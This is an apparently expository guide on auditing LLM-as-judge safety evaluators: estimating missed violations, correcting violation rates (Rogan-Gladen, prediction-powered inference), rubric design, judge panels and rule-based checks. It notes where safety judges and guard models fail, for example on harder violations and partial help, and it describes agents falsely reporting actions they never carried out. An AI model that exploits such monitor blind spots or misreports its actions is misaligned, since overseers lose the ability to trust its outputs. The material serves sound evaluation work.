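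Exact repeats are an extreme case. In Zeng and colleagues' data, 37.4% of the flagged messages duplicated an earlier one. The phrase list flagged 6,403 messages as jailbreak attempts, but these contained only 2,199 distinct texts. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that the repeats make their Wilson intervals too narrow.

The simplest remedy is to label one response per request and use more requests. If the evaluator needs several responses per request, resampling whole requests gives a more accurate interval. Reynolds did this in the pilot on prompt instructions. Resampling works poorly with few requests because there is little variety to draw from. Removing duplicates also helps, but it changes what the audit measures. In Zeng and colleagues' data, one jailbreak template accounted for 191 of the flagged messages and would count only once after deduplication.

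#### A published audit, recalculated

The human check in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* has this problem and also uses the wrong denominator. As calculated earlier, its judge missed about 13% of the violations, rather than the 9.6% that the paper gives. The paper's "false positive rate" of 3.7% divides 10 false alarms by all 270 labelled responses. Only about 75 of those responses were safe, so the judge wrongly flagged about 13% of the safe ones. The paper's comment that the judge is "rarely too strict" therefore understates how often it flags safe responses.

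These corrected figures rely on counts calculated from the published precision. The counts are plausible because they imply that the judge flagged 66% of the labelled responses, close to the 64.8% it flagged in the whole study.

The 95% interval for the share of violations missed is 9% to 19% if the responses are treated as independent. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the study's 1,440 responses came from only 60 basic requests. The researchers wrote each request in eight versions, covering two languages and four time frames, and gave every version to three models. The 270 labelled responses therefore averaged 4.5 per basic request.

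### Planting known violations

An evaluator can also measure recall by planting violations. The evaluator starts with responses that people have confirmed are safe, adds a known violation to each, and mixes them with ordinary responses. The judge's recall on the planted violations is the share of them it flags. If it flags 80 of 100, recall is 80%, with an interval of 71% to 87%.

The judge should also label unaltered copies of the same responses. Without them, a judge that flagged everything would appear perfect. The experiment on omissions in clinical notes compared notes that lacked a fact with complete versions in this way.

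Planting is most useful for violations that are too rare to turn up in a random sample. If a severe kind of violation occurs once in 100,000 responses, people would have to label about 3 million responses to expect to find 30 violations, but an evaluator could write 30 in a few days.

Evaluators can also use planted violations to test the human annotators. Suppose an evaluator adds some to the sample of 200 unflagged responses, and the annotators notice only 80% of them. If they miss real violations at the same rate, the 7 real violations they found imply about 8.75 in the sample, and the judge's estimated recall falls from 67% to 62%.

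The main limitation is that planted violations may differ from real ones. The judge in the running example catches 94% of plain violations but only 40% of harder ones. If the evaluator planted 90 plain violations and 10 harder ones, measured recall would be about 89% instead of 67%. Weighting the two results by how often each kind really occurs would correct this, but estimating those frequencies takes an ordinary audit. Planted violations also can't include kinds that nobody has thought of.

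The editing can also distort the result. A sudden change of tone might make a planted violation easier to notice, and a clumsy insertion might leave it unclear whether the response breaks the policy. If a language model writes the violations, it may produce mainly the kinds that language models recognise. The confidence interval doesn't account for these problems because it reflects only the number of planted cases.

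Planted violations are therefore more reliable for comparing a judge's recall across kinds of violation, or before and after an update, than for estimating its recall in ordinary use. To detect changes over time, an evaluator can also test the judge on real content with trusted labels. Pinterest regularly retests its labelling model on sets of content labelled by its policy experts, and it refreshes those sets as its content and policies change.

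## How should a judge's violation rate be corrected and reported?

An evaluator who has audited a judge can use the judge's measured error rates to estimate the true violation rate from the raw one. In the running example, the judge flagged 71 of 1,000 responses, a raw rate of 7.1%, when the true rate was 10%.

Judging more responses doesn't close this gap. The ordinary 95% interval for 71 flags in 1,000 responses is 5.7% to 8.9%, which excludes the true rate. With 710 flags in 10,000, the interval would narrow to 6.6% to 7.6%. These intervals account for chance in which responses were sampled, but not for the judge's mistakes.

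### Correcting for precision alone

Multiplying the raw rate by precision gives the share of all responses that the judge correctly flagged:

7.1% × 94.4% = 6.7%

Those responses are only 67% of the violations, so the next step is to divide by recall:

true rate = raw rate × precision / recall = 6.7% / 0.67 = 10%

Some papers stop after the first step. Gao recommends reporting the attack success rate multiplied by the judge's precision, alongside the raw rate. In the running example, this would lower the rate from 7.1% to 6.7%, which is further from the true rate. The correction removes the judge's 4 false alarms, which had partly offset its 33 misses.

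Gao acknowledges that multiplying a judge's raw violation rate by its precision doesn't fix low recall. In that study, the HarmBench classifier found 97% of violations, so the correction lowers its raw rate from 53% to 44%, close to the 45% found by people. Qwen2.5-7B found only 17% of violations, and the correction lowers its raw rate from 8.4% to 7.9%, far below the human rate.

Precision alone is therefore enough when recall is close to 100%. *Defense-as-Skill* (2026), a paper on protecting AI agents from attacks, may be such a case. Its researchers checked equal shares of the attacks that the judge had labelled successful and unsuccessful. All the mistakes they found were false alarms, so the raw success rate was probably too high. But they warn that finding no misses in the sample doesn't mean the judge made none.

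The corrected rate can also be reported as a minimum, because correctly flagged violations can't outnumber all violations. In the running example, "at least 6.7%" would be true, apart from sampling error in the precision figure. If the judge has the same recall for two models, multiplying each model's raw rate by the precision measured on that model gives the right ratio between their true rates, although both corrected rates are too low.

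When one flagged response is enough to count a request as a success, the chance that the success is real depends on how many responses were flagged. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, a single StrongREJECT flag had a 22% chance of being correct. If errors were independent, the chance that at least one of five flags for the same request is correct would be 71%. The paper recommends collecting several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first.

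### The Rogan-Gladen estimator

Precision depends on how common violations are, so a judge's precision measured on one model can be wrong for another, even if its false-positive and false-negative rates are the same on both. In 1978, Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction that avoids this problem, which they developed to estimate how common a disease was from an imperfect screening test.

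Their method starts from the two sources of a judge's flags, violations it catches and safe responses it flags by mistake:

raw rate = recall × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives the Rogan-Gladen estimator:

true rate = (raw rate + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

In the running example, specificity is 99.56%, so:

true rate = (0.071 + 0.9956 − 1) / (0.67 + 0.9956 − 1) = 0.0666 / 0.6656 = 10%

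The numerator subtracts the flags the judge would raise if every response were safe. The denominator is Youden's J, which is recall minus the false positive rate.

Suppose the evaluator now uses the judge on a safer model with a true rate of 1%, and the judge's recall and specificity stay the same. The raw rate would be 1.11%. The Rogan-Gladen estimate would be 1%, but the first formula, with the old precision of 94%, would give 1.6%.

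The estimator can also produce impossible values. If the judge flagged only 2 of 1,000 responses, fewer than the false alarms expected at this specificity, the estimate would be −0.4%. The usual solution is to report 0%, but the upper end of the interval is then more informative than the estimate.

### How uncertain is the corrected rate?

The evaluator knows recall and specificity only from a sample, and the corrected rate inherits that uncertainty. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula for the variance of the Rogan-Gladen estimate. Write θ for the true violation rate, r for the raw rate, R for recall and S for specificity. The judge labels n responses, and a separate human-labelled sample contains v violations and s safe responses:

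variance = [r(1 − r)/n + (1 − θ)² S(1 − S)/s + θ² R(1 − R)/v] / (R + S − 1)²

The positive class is a correct answer in the paper but a violation here. The paper's sensitivity therefore corresponds to recall, the share of violations that the judge flags, and its accuracy corresponds to the violation rate. An evaluator who instead uses safe responses as the positive class must swap recall and specificity, and will get the share of safe responses.

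The three terms in brackets are the uncertainty in the raw rate, specificity and recall. The approximate 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of the variance. The table applies this to the running example with 300 human labels, 30 of them violations.

| Data | 95% interval, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 300 human labels, no judge | ±3.4 |
| 300 human labels and 1,000 other judged responses | ±3.6 |
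| 300 human labels and unlimited judged responses | ±2.7 |

With 1,000 judged responses, the corrected rate is slightly more uncertain than the rate from the human labels alone, so an evaluator would do better to ignore the judge and report that people found 30 violations in 300 responses. The judge starts to help at about 1,400 judged responses. Even an unlimited number would reduce the uncertainty only as much as about 160 more human labels, because recall is still estimated from only 30 violations.

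For small samples, Lee and colleagues use an adjusted interval that adds a few imaginary successes and failures to each count. In the previous section's random sample of 300 responses, the judge caught 20 of 30 violations and wrongly flagged 1 of 270 safe responses. For that sample, the estimated violation rate is 10.2%, and the adjusted interval runs from 6.8% to 14.4%.

#### How good the judge has to be

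Lee and colleagues also work out when this correction beats human labels alone, given unlimited judged responses and a fixed number of human labels. If the judge's recall and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85%. Just above that threshold, the judge helps only when the true violation rate is near 50%. With recall and specificity of 90%, it helps when the true rate is between about 17% and 83%. The judge in the running example helps at a true rate of 10% only because its specificity is so high.

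None of the seven judges tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, met the condition, though stronger judges such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, even the smaller GPT-4.1-mini met it. Both benchmarks involve preferences, so these results don't show how often safety judges would meet it.

#### Choosing the mix of human labels

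A different mix of human labels can narrow the interval. Lee and colleagues give a rule that uses a small pilot to decide how to divide a fixed number of labels between the two classes. Under this rule, the running example would use about 120 violations and 180 safe responses instead of 30 and 270. The interval would then be ±3.0 points with 1,000 judged responses and ±1.8 with unlimited ones.

Evaluators don't know which responses are violations until people label them. At a true rate of 10%, people would need to label about 1,200 random responses to find 120 violations, and those labels alone would estimate the violation rate with an interval of ±1.7 points. The rule is therefore mainly useful to an evaluator who already has a collection of labelled violations, and those violations must be as hard for the judge to recognise as the model's own.

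### Prediction-powered inference

The Rogan-Gladen estimator uses the human labels only to measure the judge's error rates. If people labelled a random sample of the same model's responses, their labels also provide direct evidence about the violation rate, but the estimator does not use it. Prediction-powered inference uses this evidence. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues developed the method for scientific data in general in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023).

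The method starts with the judge's rate on the responses that people did not label, which is 7.1% in the running example. It then compares the judge with people on the 300 labelled responses. The judge flagged 21 of them (7%) and people found 30 violations (10%), so the judge's rate was 3 points too low. Adding those 3 points to 7.1% gives an estimate of 10.1%. As a formula:

estimate = judge's rate on unlabelled responses − (judge's rate − human rate on labelled responses)

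Angelopoulos and colleagues call the part in brackets the rectifier. Its uncertainty and that of the judge's rate both enter the interval:

estimate ± 1.96 × √(variance of the differences / labelled responses + variance of the judge's labels / unlabelled responses)

Each difference is the judge's label minus the human label for one response, where 1 means a violation and 0 means a safe response. The judge and the annotators agreed on 289 of the 300 responses, so most differences are zero and their variance is small. The interval is ±2.7 points, compared with ±3.4 for the human labels alone.

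A poor judge could make this interval wider than the one from human labels. *PPI++* (2023) describes a refinement that avoids this by giving the judge a weight, λ:

estimate = human rate + λ × (judge's rate on unlabelled responses − judge's rate on labelled responses)

The estimate is the human rate when λ is 0 and the original prediction-powered estimate when λ is 1. The method chooses the λ that minimises the variance, which is about 0.7 here. If a judge's labels carry little information, λ is near zero.

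For yes-or-no labels, a simpler calculation gives practically the same answer, as Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove for large samples. The judge flagged 92 of all 1,300 responses, and people confirmed 20 of the 21 flags they checked. They also found 10 violations among 279 unflagged responses. Scaling up both groups gives:

92 × 20/21 + 1,208 × 10/279 ≈ 88 + 43 = 131 violations, or 10.1%

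This is the same reweighting that an evaluator would use after sampling flagged and unflagged responses separately.

#### How much the methods differ

The next table compares the methods on the running example, with 300 randomly chosen human labels in every case.

| Method | 1,000 other judged responses | Unlimited judged responses |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±3.4 points | ±3.4 points |
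| Rogan-Gladen | ±3.6 | ±2.7 |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±2.7 | ±2.2 |
| PPI++ | ±2.5 | ±2.1 |

Chen and colleagues prove that, in large samples from one population, prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than Rogan-Gladen unless the judge is perfect. They also tested the methods on votes from Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges and human labels for a tenth of the data, or about 40 to 50 votes. The 90% intervals for a model's win rate were 27 to 30 percentage points wide with PPI++ and 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan-Gladen, which makes the Rogan-Gladen intervals almost useless. In several cases, the interval around the uncorrected win rate did not contain the true rate in any of 1,000 random divisions of the data.

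These judges were weak, with Youden's J between 0.14 and 0.46, so the methods would differ less for most judges with good recall and specificity.

#### A limit on what any correction can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, show that even unlimited judge labels can replace only so many human ones. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's labels and the human labels, an unbiased correction can multiply the effective number of human labels by at most:

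1 / (1 − ρ²)

In the running example, ρ² is about 0.60, so adding judge labels could make 300 human labels as informative as about 760 at most. Mishra and colleagues tested a booking-assistant judge that wrongly flagged 121 of 165 compliant cases. Its ρ² is only 0.03, so even unlimited labels from it would make 207 human labels only as informative as about 213.

Dorner and colleagues also prove that the factor is at most 2 when the judge's accuracy is no higher than the evaluated model's score. In a safety test, the model's score is its share of safe responses, which is also the accuracy of a judge that never flags anything. A judge's accuracy is therefore no higher than the model's score whenever at least half of its flags are false alarms. This is common when violations are rare, so judges are least able to replace human labels when people must label many responses to find each violation.

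The limit applies when people label responses chosen at random from the full set. Better sampling can increase the gain somewhat, although Dorner and colleagues found that dividing the data into groups rarely raised it above a factor of 2.

### When the labelled responses differ from the rest

Rogan-Gladen assumes that the judge's recall and specificity are the same on the human-labelled responses as on the others. Prediction-powered inference instead assumes that the judge's rate is too high or too low by the same number of percentage points in both groups. That error depends on the violation rate as well as on recall and specificity.

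The table applies an audit of the running example's model to two others: the safer model, with a true rate of 1%, and Model B from the earlier comparison, whose violations were mostly of the harder kind. The figures leave out sampling error.

| New model | True rate | Raw rate | Rogan-Gladen | Prediction-powered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer violations, same recall and specificity | 1% | 1.1% | 1.0% | 4.0% |
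| Model B, lower recall | 12% | 6.3% | 8.8% | 9.2% |

On the safer model, Rogan-Gladen gives the correct rate, but prediction-powered inference is badly wrong because it adds 2.9 points for misses that mostly did not occur. This is the main reason Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan-Gladen despite its wider intervals. They argue that evaluators often collect human labels once and reuse them on new data with a different violation rate.

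Both methods fail on Model B because the judge's recall has changed. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that response length, style or prompt type could cause such a change, as agents' trajectories can.

Measuring error rates separately for each kind of response can help, as described earlier. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) offers a related statistical model that includes the judge's true and false positive rates and can let them vary between kinds of output. Neither approach helps with a difference in error rates that nobody has thought to measure.

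The choice between the methods therefore depends mostly on where the human labels came from. If people labelled a random sample of the responses under study, prediction-powered inference is better because random sampling satisfies its assumption. If the labels came from an older or enriched set, only Rogan-Gladen is suitable, and the evaluator needs evidence that the judge's recall and specificity have not changed.

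### Weak judges and shared audits

Reusing one audit for several models saves labels, but it can make a comparison worse. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, calls this shared calibration. If an evaluator corrects two models' rates with the same recall and specificity, the Rogan-Gladen estimate of the difference between them is:

corrected difference = difference in raw rates / J

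J is positive for any judge that does better than chance, so this correction enlarges the difference between two models' rates but never changes which model looks safer. If the raw rates are in the wrong order, as they were for Models A and B, the corrected rates will be too. A weak judge exaggerates this error much more, since a J of 0.2 would multiply the raw difference by five.

Fiedler tested this on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, read the reasoning of two smaller models without the final answer and decided whether it led to the correct answer. The positive class was therefore correct reasoning, not a violation. Fiedler measured the judges' error rates on one model, Qwen 2.5 7B, and used them to correct the results for both models.

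The table gives Gemma 3 12B's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge. The ranges are 95% intervals.

| Estimate of the difference | Biology | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +0.3 |
| Raw judge labels | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared audit | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate audits | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) |
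| PPI++, separate audits | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) |

Gemma was more accurate than Qwen in biology, but with the shared audit, its estimated accuracy was 33 points lower, and the interval for the difference was entirely below zero. The judge's J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and 0.09 for Gemma's, so the judge could hardly distinguish Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Auditing each model separately removed this false certainty but made the Rogan-Gladen interval too wide to be useful. PPI++ ranked the models correctly but overestimated the difference, and its interval excluded the true value.

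Mathematics is in some ways the more worrying case. J was moderate for both models (0.40 and 0.52), and the interval for their difference included zero, so an evaluator could have concluded that sharing the audit was safe. But the shared correction still produced a statistically clear difference between two nearly equal models.

A judge can also estimate the difference between two models accurately while getting each model's accuracy badly wrong. On law questions, Mistral Large estimated the two models' accuracy at 72% and 70%, when the true figures were 33% and 31%. The errors happened to cancel, so the estimated difference was almost exactly right.

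Fiedler recommends measuring J for each model and reporting the difference with an interval. An interval that excludes zero is a reason not to share the audit between models, but one that includes zero doesn't prove that sharing is safe. If J is low for any model, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim rather than choosing the method that gives the most convenient result. Earlier epidemiological work supports this caution. In a 2003 analysis that Fiedler cites, Matthias Greiner found that a Rogan-Gladen estimate can have a larger average squared error than the raw rate.

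The study covers two judges and a few subjects, and grading reasoning is a different task from labelling violations. But the formula for the corrected difference applies to any yes-or-no label, so sharing an audit carries the same risk in safety tests.

### Modelling the judge and the evaluated models together

An evaluator comparing many models or judges may want a single analysis that covers all of them. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, has published a framework for this. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes it in full, and the institute's *LLM judges on trial* summarizes it.

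The framework uses generalised linear models, which express an outcome as a weighted sum of several influences. For violation labels, a simple version would be:

log-odds of a "violation" label = baseline + labeller + evaluated model + (labeller × evaluated model)

The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)), a scale on which effects can be added without producing probabilities below 0% or above 100%. The "labeller" term measures whether the judge flags more or fewer responses than people do. In the running example, it would be about −0.37 for the judge relative to people. The "evaluated model" term measures how the models differ. The last term measures whether the gap between the judge and people changes from one model to another. If it does, using one audit for several models may be unreliable.

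Dubois and colleagues estimate these terms with Bayesian methods, which give a range of plausible values for each one. Evaluators can add terms for individual items, response length, or differences in strictness between annotators. The institute provides the software as an open-source package called HiBayes.

The simple version of the framework compares how often the judge and people flag responses, so it can't replace a table of the judge's errors. A judge that missed 20 violations and wrongly flagged 20 safe responses would have a labeller effect of about zero. Adding terms for individual items can reveal these disagreements. The paper's examples use simulated data, so they show how the framework works but not how much it improves real safety evaluations.

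### A report of the running example

A reader needs enough detail to repeat the correction and to see which choices affected it. The table shows what an evaluator could publish for the running example. The details about annotators and disputed labels are invented.

| Item | What the evaluator reports |
|---|---|
| Judge | Exact model version, date of use, settings and full prompt |
| Policy | Version number and full text, the same for the judge and the annotators |
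| Responses | 1,300 from one model, each to a different request, chosen at random from the test set |
| Human labels | 300 of the 1,300, chosen at random; two annotators who did not see the judge's labels, and a third who settled disagreements |
| Violations | 20 flagged by the judge, 10 missed |
| Safe responses | 1 flagged by the judge, 269 not flagged |
| Recall | 67% (95% interval 49% to 81%) |
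| Specificity | 99.6% (97.9% to 99.9%) |
| Precision | 95% (77% to 99%) |
| Youden's J | 0.66 (0.49 to 0.83) |
| Disputed labels | 6, none flagged by the judge; counted as safe. Counting them as violations would raise the corrected rate to 12.1% |
| Raw violation rate | 7.1% (92 of 1,300) |
| Corrected violation rate | 10.1% (7.6% to 12.6%), by PPI++ |
| What the interval covers | Chance in the choice of responses, but not mistakes by the annotators or changes in the judge |

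The four counts of violations and safe responses are the most important entries, because readers can use them to calculate the other measures and try a different correction. The intervals for recall, specificity and precision are Wilson intervals.

Updating the judge can change the violation rate even when the responses stay the same. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, tested Qwen3 models of increasing size and successive MiniMax releases as judges. Between consecutive versions, only the step from Qwen3's 1.7-billion-parameter model to its 4-billion-parameter model brought a robust improvement. Evaluators should therefore run each updated judge on the human-labelled responses.

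A report that compares models should also give the difference between their corrected rates, with its own interval. If the models answered the same requests, Fiedler recommends keeping each pair of answers together when resampling the data to calculate that interval.

#### Wording the result

A badly worded summary of these results would be:

"The model violated our policy in 7.1% of responses, according to a judge with 95% precision."

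It presents the raw rate as the model's violation rate, and many readers would take the high precision as evidence that 7.1% is about right. A better version would be:

"We estimate that 10.1% of the model's responses to our test requests violate the policy (95% interval 7.6% to 12.6%). The judge flagged 7.1%, but it missed 10 of the 30 violations that annotators found in a random sample of 300 responses."

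#### When the raw rate is a lower bound

A judge's raw violation rate is lower than the true rate only if the judge misses more violations than it falsely flags, or equivalently, if its precision is higher than its recall. High precision alone therefore doesn't justify describing the raw rate as a lower bound, as evaluators sometimes do.

In the random sample, 10 of the judge's 11 errors were misses. If both kinds of error were equally common, a split that uneven would occur only about 1% of the time, so there is good evidence that the raw rate is too low. But it would be too high for a model with few violations. Lee and colleagues give the rate at which the two kinds of error balance:

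(1 − specificity) / (2 − recall − specificity)

For the judge in the running example, this is about 1.3%. At a true rate of 1%, its false alarms would outnumber its misses, so the raw rate would be slightly too high.

*Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* calls its attack success rates "conservative lower bounds". This is consistent with the human-labelled sample, in which its judge had 26 misses and 10 false alarms. If the sample's precision and recall held for the whole study, the overall success rate would be about 71% rather than the reported 65%. The paper also reports rates for individual models, languages and time frames, but each of these is a lower bound only if misses outnumbered false alarms in that group too.

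## Can better rubrics, extra judges or fixed checks find the missed violations?

Better rubrics, extra judges and fixed checks can all find some missed violations, but none reliably finds the ones that every judge misses. The corrections in the previous section estimate how many violations a judge missed but don't identify them. A developer needs to identify them to block those responses or retrain the model.

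A remedy is useful only if the recall it adds is worth the extra false alarms. The simplest baseline is to lower the threshold, which in the running example can raise recall from 67% to 95% but increases false alarms from 4 to 71. A new rubric or a second judge should improve on that trade-off.

### Rubrics that say where the boundary is

A rubric is the part of a judge's prompt that explains what counts as a violation. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (Beno, 2026) tested how much a fuller rubric helps. The judges decided whether actions proposed by coding agents broke rules, such as a ban on permanently deleting data. Most of the judges were decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text.

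A decision model called Jev 1.14 had a recall of 89.3% and a false positive rate of 2.5% when the rubric defined each rule in one sentence. When the rubric also gave examples of what each rule did and didn't cover, recall rose to 98.2% and the false positive rate fell to 0.8%. Recall rose on all 23 models in the comparison, by 5.5 to 26.1 percentage points. False positives also fell on 21 of them, an improvement in both measures that moving a threshold can't produce.

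The labels followed a detailed rulebook, and the short definitions left out many of its boundaries. The examples probably helped because they supplied some of that missing policy. When Beno replaced the names of commands and tools in the examples with general descriptions, recall for the ten strongest models changed by half a point or less, so those models were not just matching words.

The results may be somewhat inflated. Language models wrote and labelled all the actions, and Claude Opus 5.5 produced both the examples and one set of labels. Beno works for the company that sells the policy tool. Still, the examples raised Jev's recall from 84.6% to 95.6% on 16 new scenarios.

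A fuller rubric helps less if the judge doesn't follow it, and most of the judges that Alloula and colleagues tested kept to their usual standard when the policy changed. Results for one policy also may not apply to another. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, GPT-5.4-mini was the judge least affected by rewording one policy but the most affected by rewording a second.

#### Rubrics for individual requests

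A rubric can also be specific to one request. In *Beyond Binary Labels*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) had a model write a rubric for each request in a safety benchmark, listing the harms a response might contain, with exemptions such as general explanation. On 236 responses, a judge with these rubrics agreed with people 95.3% of the time, compared with 87.3% for the same judge with a generic safety prompt. That is about 19 more correct labels, but the agreement figures don't show how many of those were for violations.

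Explicit rules about partial help may address one of the most common misses. The rubric in *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) counts partial assistance as harmful if someone could act on it, even if the response includes a disclaimer. The judge missed 3 of 366 harmful responses and wrongly flagged 6 of 258 safe ones. The researchers compared three rubrics on the same responses, so the best rubric may do worse on new responses.

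#### When more structure makes grading worse

*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, compared five ways of prompting a model to grade open-ended answers. The simplest, called single rubric, puts the instructions, scoring scale and answer into one prompt. The study reports that single rubric reduced error by 9 to 25 percentage points, but this range comes from only two of the four benchmarks it was tested on. Error fell by 9 points on a set of biology tasks for agents and by 21 to 25 points on HarmBench, depending on the model.

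These reductions are relative to older or smaller models given the same rubric, so they mainly show the benefit of a better model. Results from a single model are more informative about rubric design. On HarmBench, GPT-4.1 had an error of 0.10 with the single rubric, 0.24 with the rubric split into weighted criteria, and 0.44 after a model rewrote the rubric in more detail.

The error here is the average distance between the judge's score and the human score, as a share of the scale. For yes-or-no labels, it equals one minus accuracy, so it doesn't measure recall or show how many of the mistakes were missed violations.

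*Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana, 2026) reports both kinds of error on HarmBench's 596 human-labelled responses. Each cell in the table gives recall, then the false positive rate.

| Method | Gemma 4 12B | Qwen 3.5 9B | Ministral 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain yes-or-no question | 59%, 18% | 1%, 1% | 3%, 2% |
| StrongREJECT rubric | 16%, 4% | 23%, 7% | 13%, 6% |
| Reconstructing the request | 71%, 7% | 64%, 9% | 39%, 5% |

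Under the StrongREJECT rubric, a judge checks whether the model refused and rates how specific and convincing its answer was. With Gemma, the rubric reduced false alarms but also removed most of the recall. The 0.5 cutoff may partly explain this. Davis and colleagues chose it because the original rubric doesn't set one.

The third method breaks the judgment into smaller tasks. A model reads only the response and writes the request that it would answer. It then compares this reconstruction with several decoys to see which, if any, matches the original request. The response counts as a violation if the reconstruction is chosen as the match in most of the comparisons. This method gave the highest recall with all three models, but with five decoys it takes at least seven model calls per response. It also misses many responses that give only partial help, because an incomplete answer may not reveal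 the request. It caught between 39% and 67% of a set of incomplete but harmful answers from SORRY-Bench.

### Three judges instead of one

Suppose three judges each have the running example's recall of 67% and specificity of 99.6%, and their errors are independent. If one flag is enough, the judges miss a violation only when all three miss it. If a majority must agree, at least two have to catch it:

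recall if any judge flags = 1 − 0.33³ = 96.4%

recall if a majority flags = 0.67³ + 3 × 0.67² × 0.33 = 74.5%

| Rule | Violations caught, of 100 | False alarms, of 900 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 67 | 4 | 94% |
| Any of three flags | 96 | 12 | 89% |
| Majority of three flags | 75 | Fewer than 1 | Over 99% |

Under these assumptions, the "any judge flags" rule is much better than a lower threshold, which would produce 71 false alarms for about the same recall. The majority rule adds little recall. It mainly removes false alarms, and this judge raises very few.

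*RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) uses the majority rule, labeling a response unsafe when at least two of three guard models flag it. A weak judge can make such a panel miss more violations than one of its members would alone. If one of the three judges in the example had a recall of only 17%, as Qwen2.5-7B did in Gao's test, the majority would catch 52% of violations, fewer than either of the other two judges alone.

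With the "any" rule, each extra judge adds false alarms. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) found a similar problem in spam filters for text messages, using a rule that flagged a message even if only a minority of detectors did. Going from three detectors to seven reduced the miss rate to below 0.3% but raised the false positive rate from 2.9% to 11.4%.

### Why shared errors shrink the gain

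Judges' errors are rarely independent, because some violations are hard for all of them. In the running example, a judge catches 94% of the plain violations and 40% of the harder ones, and each kind makes up half of the total. The next table assumes that three such judges make independent errors within each kind.

| Rule | Plain violations | Harder violations | All violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 94% | 40% | 67% |
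| Any of three flags | Almost 100% | 78% | 89% |
| Majority of three flags | 99% | 35% | 67% |

A majority vote now catches no more violations than a single judge does. It gains a little on plain violations and loses as much on harder ones, because when each judge usually misses a violation, the majority misses it even more often. Counting a violation when any judge flags it still helps, but less than before.

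Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this loss for nine models that decided whether one sentence follows from another. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of φ, the number of independent votes they are worth is:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39, so nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single judge on 71.8%. A majority vote of nine independent judges with the same error rates would have been right on about 94%. When all nine judges agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time. The task was unrelated to safety, so the correlation could be different for safety judges.

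Using a different kind of model may not make the errors independent. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared Jev, a decision model, with three ordinary language models at grading essays, dialogues and chatbot replies. On 84 of Jev's most confident errors, 96.0% of the other models' 252 answers repeated Jev's mistake. If the errors were independent, 50.3% would be expected, given how often each model gave that answer on similar items. For a second decision model, the observed rate was 86.5% and the expected rate was 47.9%.

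Some of these "errors" may be reasonable answers. Among items that several people had rated, most of Jev's confident errors were on ones the raters disagreed about. Combining the judges also helped little. No panel was significantly more accurate than its best member, and sending Jev's uncertain cases to another model improved on the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points, even with the threshold chosen in hindsight.

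Safety judges also miss many of the same violations. None of the seven guard models that Yang and colleagues tested caught more than 14% of the unsafe acrostics written by language models. Even if their errors were independent, a majority vote of seven such guards would catch less than 1% of these acrostics.

Replacing the judge can help more than adding more judges. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) describes a guard model that caught 93.2% of harmful responses when its threshold was set to allow 5% false positives. The next best model caught 65.7%. These are the developer's own figures on one benchmark, so a team would have to repeat the comparison on its own responses.

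Combining models hasn't removed the need to measure their errors either. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) uses an evaluator that combines several models, but the evaluator's error rate is still above the benchmark's target. This is one reason MLCommons doesn't publish each system's results by type of hazard.

### Fixed checks beside judges

A fixed check is ordinary code that applies the same rule every time. It works best when a violation depends on a fact the code can look up, such as whether a response contains a secret string, and badly when it depends on what the response means. Davis and colleagues also tested a rule that counts a response as a successful attack unless it begins with a known refusal phrase. On HarmBench, this rule caught 90% of violations but wrongly flagged 44% of safe responses.

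*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) tested a more suitable use of fixed checks. AI agents looked up test results and placed orders in simulated health records. The study made 416 copies of 193 correct runs, each copy with one planted error. A rule-based checker with access to the full records found 71% of the errors, and a majority vote of six language-model judges found 87%. Together, the checker and the judges found 97% (95% interval 95% to 98%).

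| Planted error | Number | Found by checker | Found by majority of judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required laboratory check skipped | 38 | 100% | 95% |
| Laboratory result ignored | 60 | 100% | 85% |
| Action reported but never carried out | 60 | 100% | 90% |
| Wrong unit | 60 | 30% | 100% |
| Wrong test, drug or referral code | 60 | 0% | 100% |
| Clinical value reported wrongly | 60 | 70% | 35% |
| All errors, including two other kinds | 416 | 71% | 87% |

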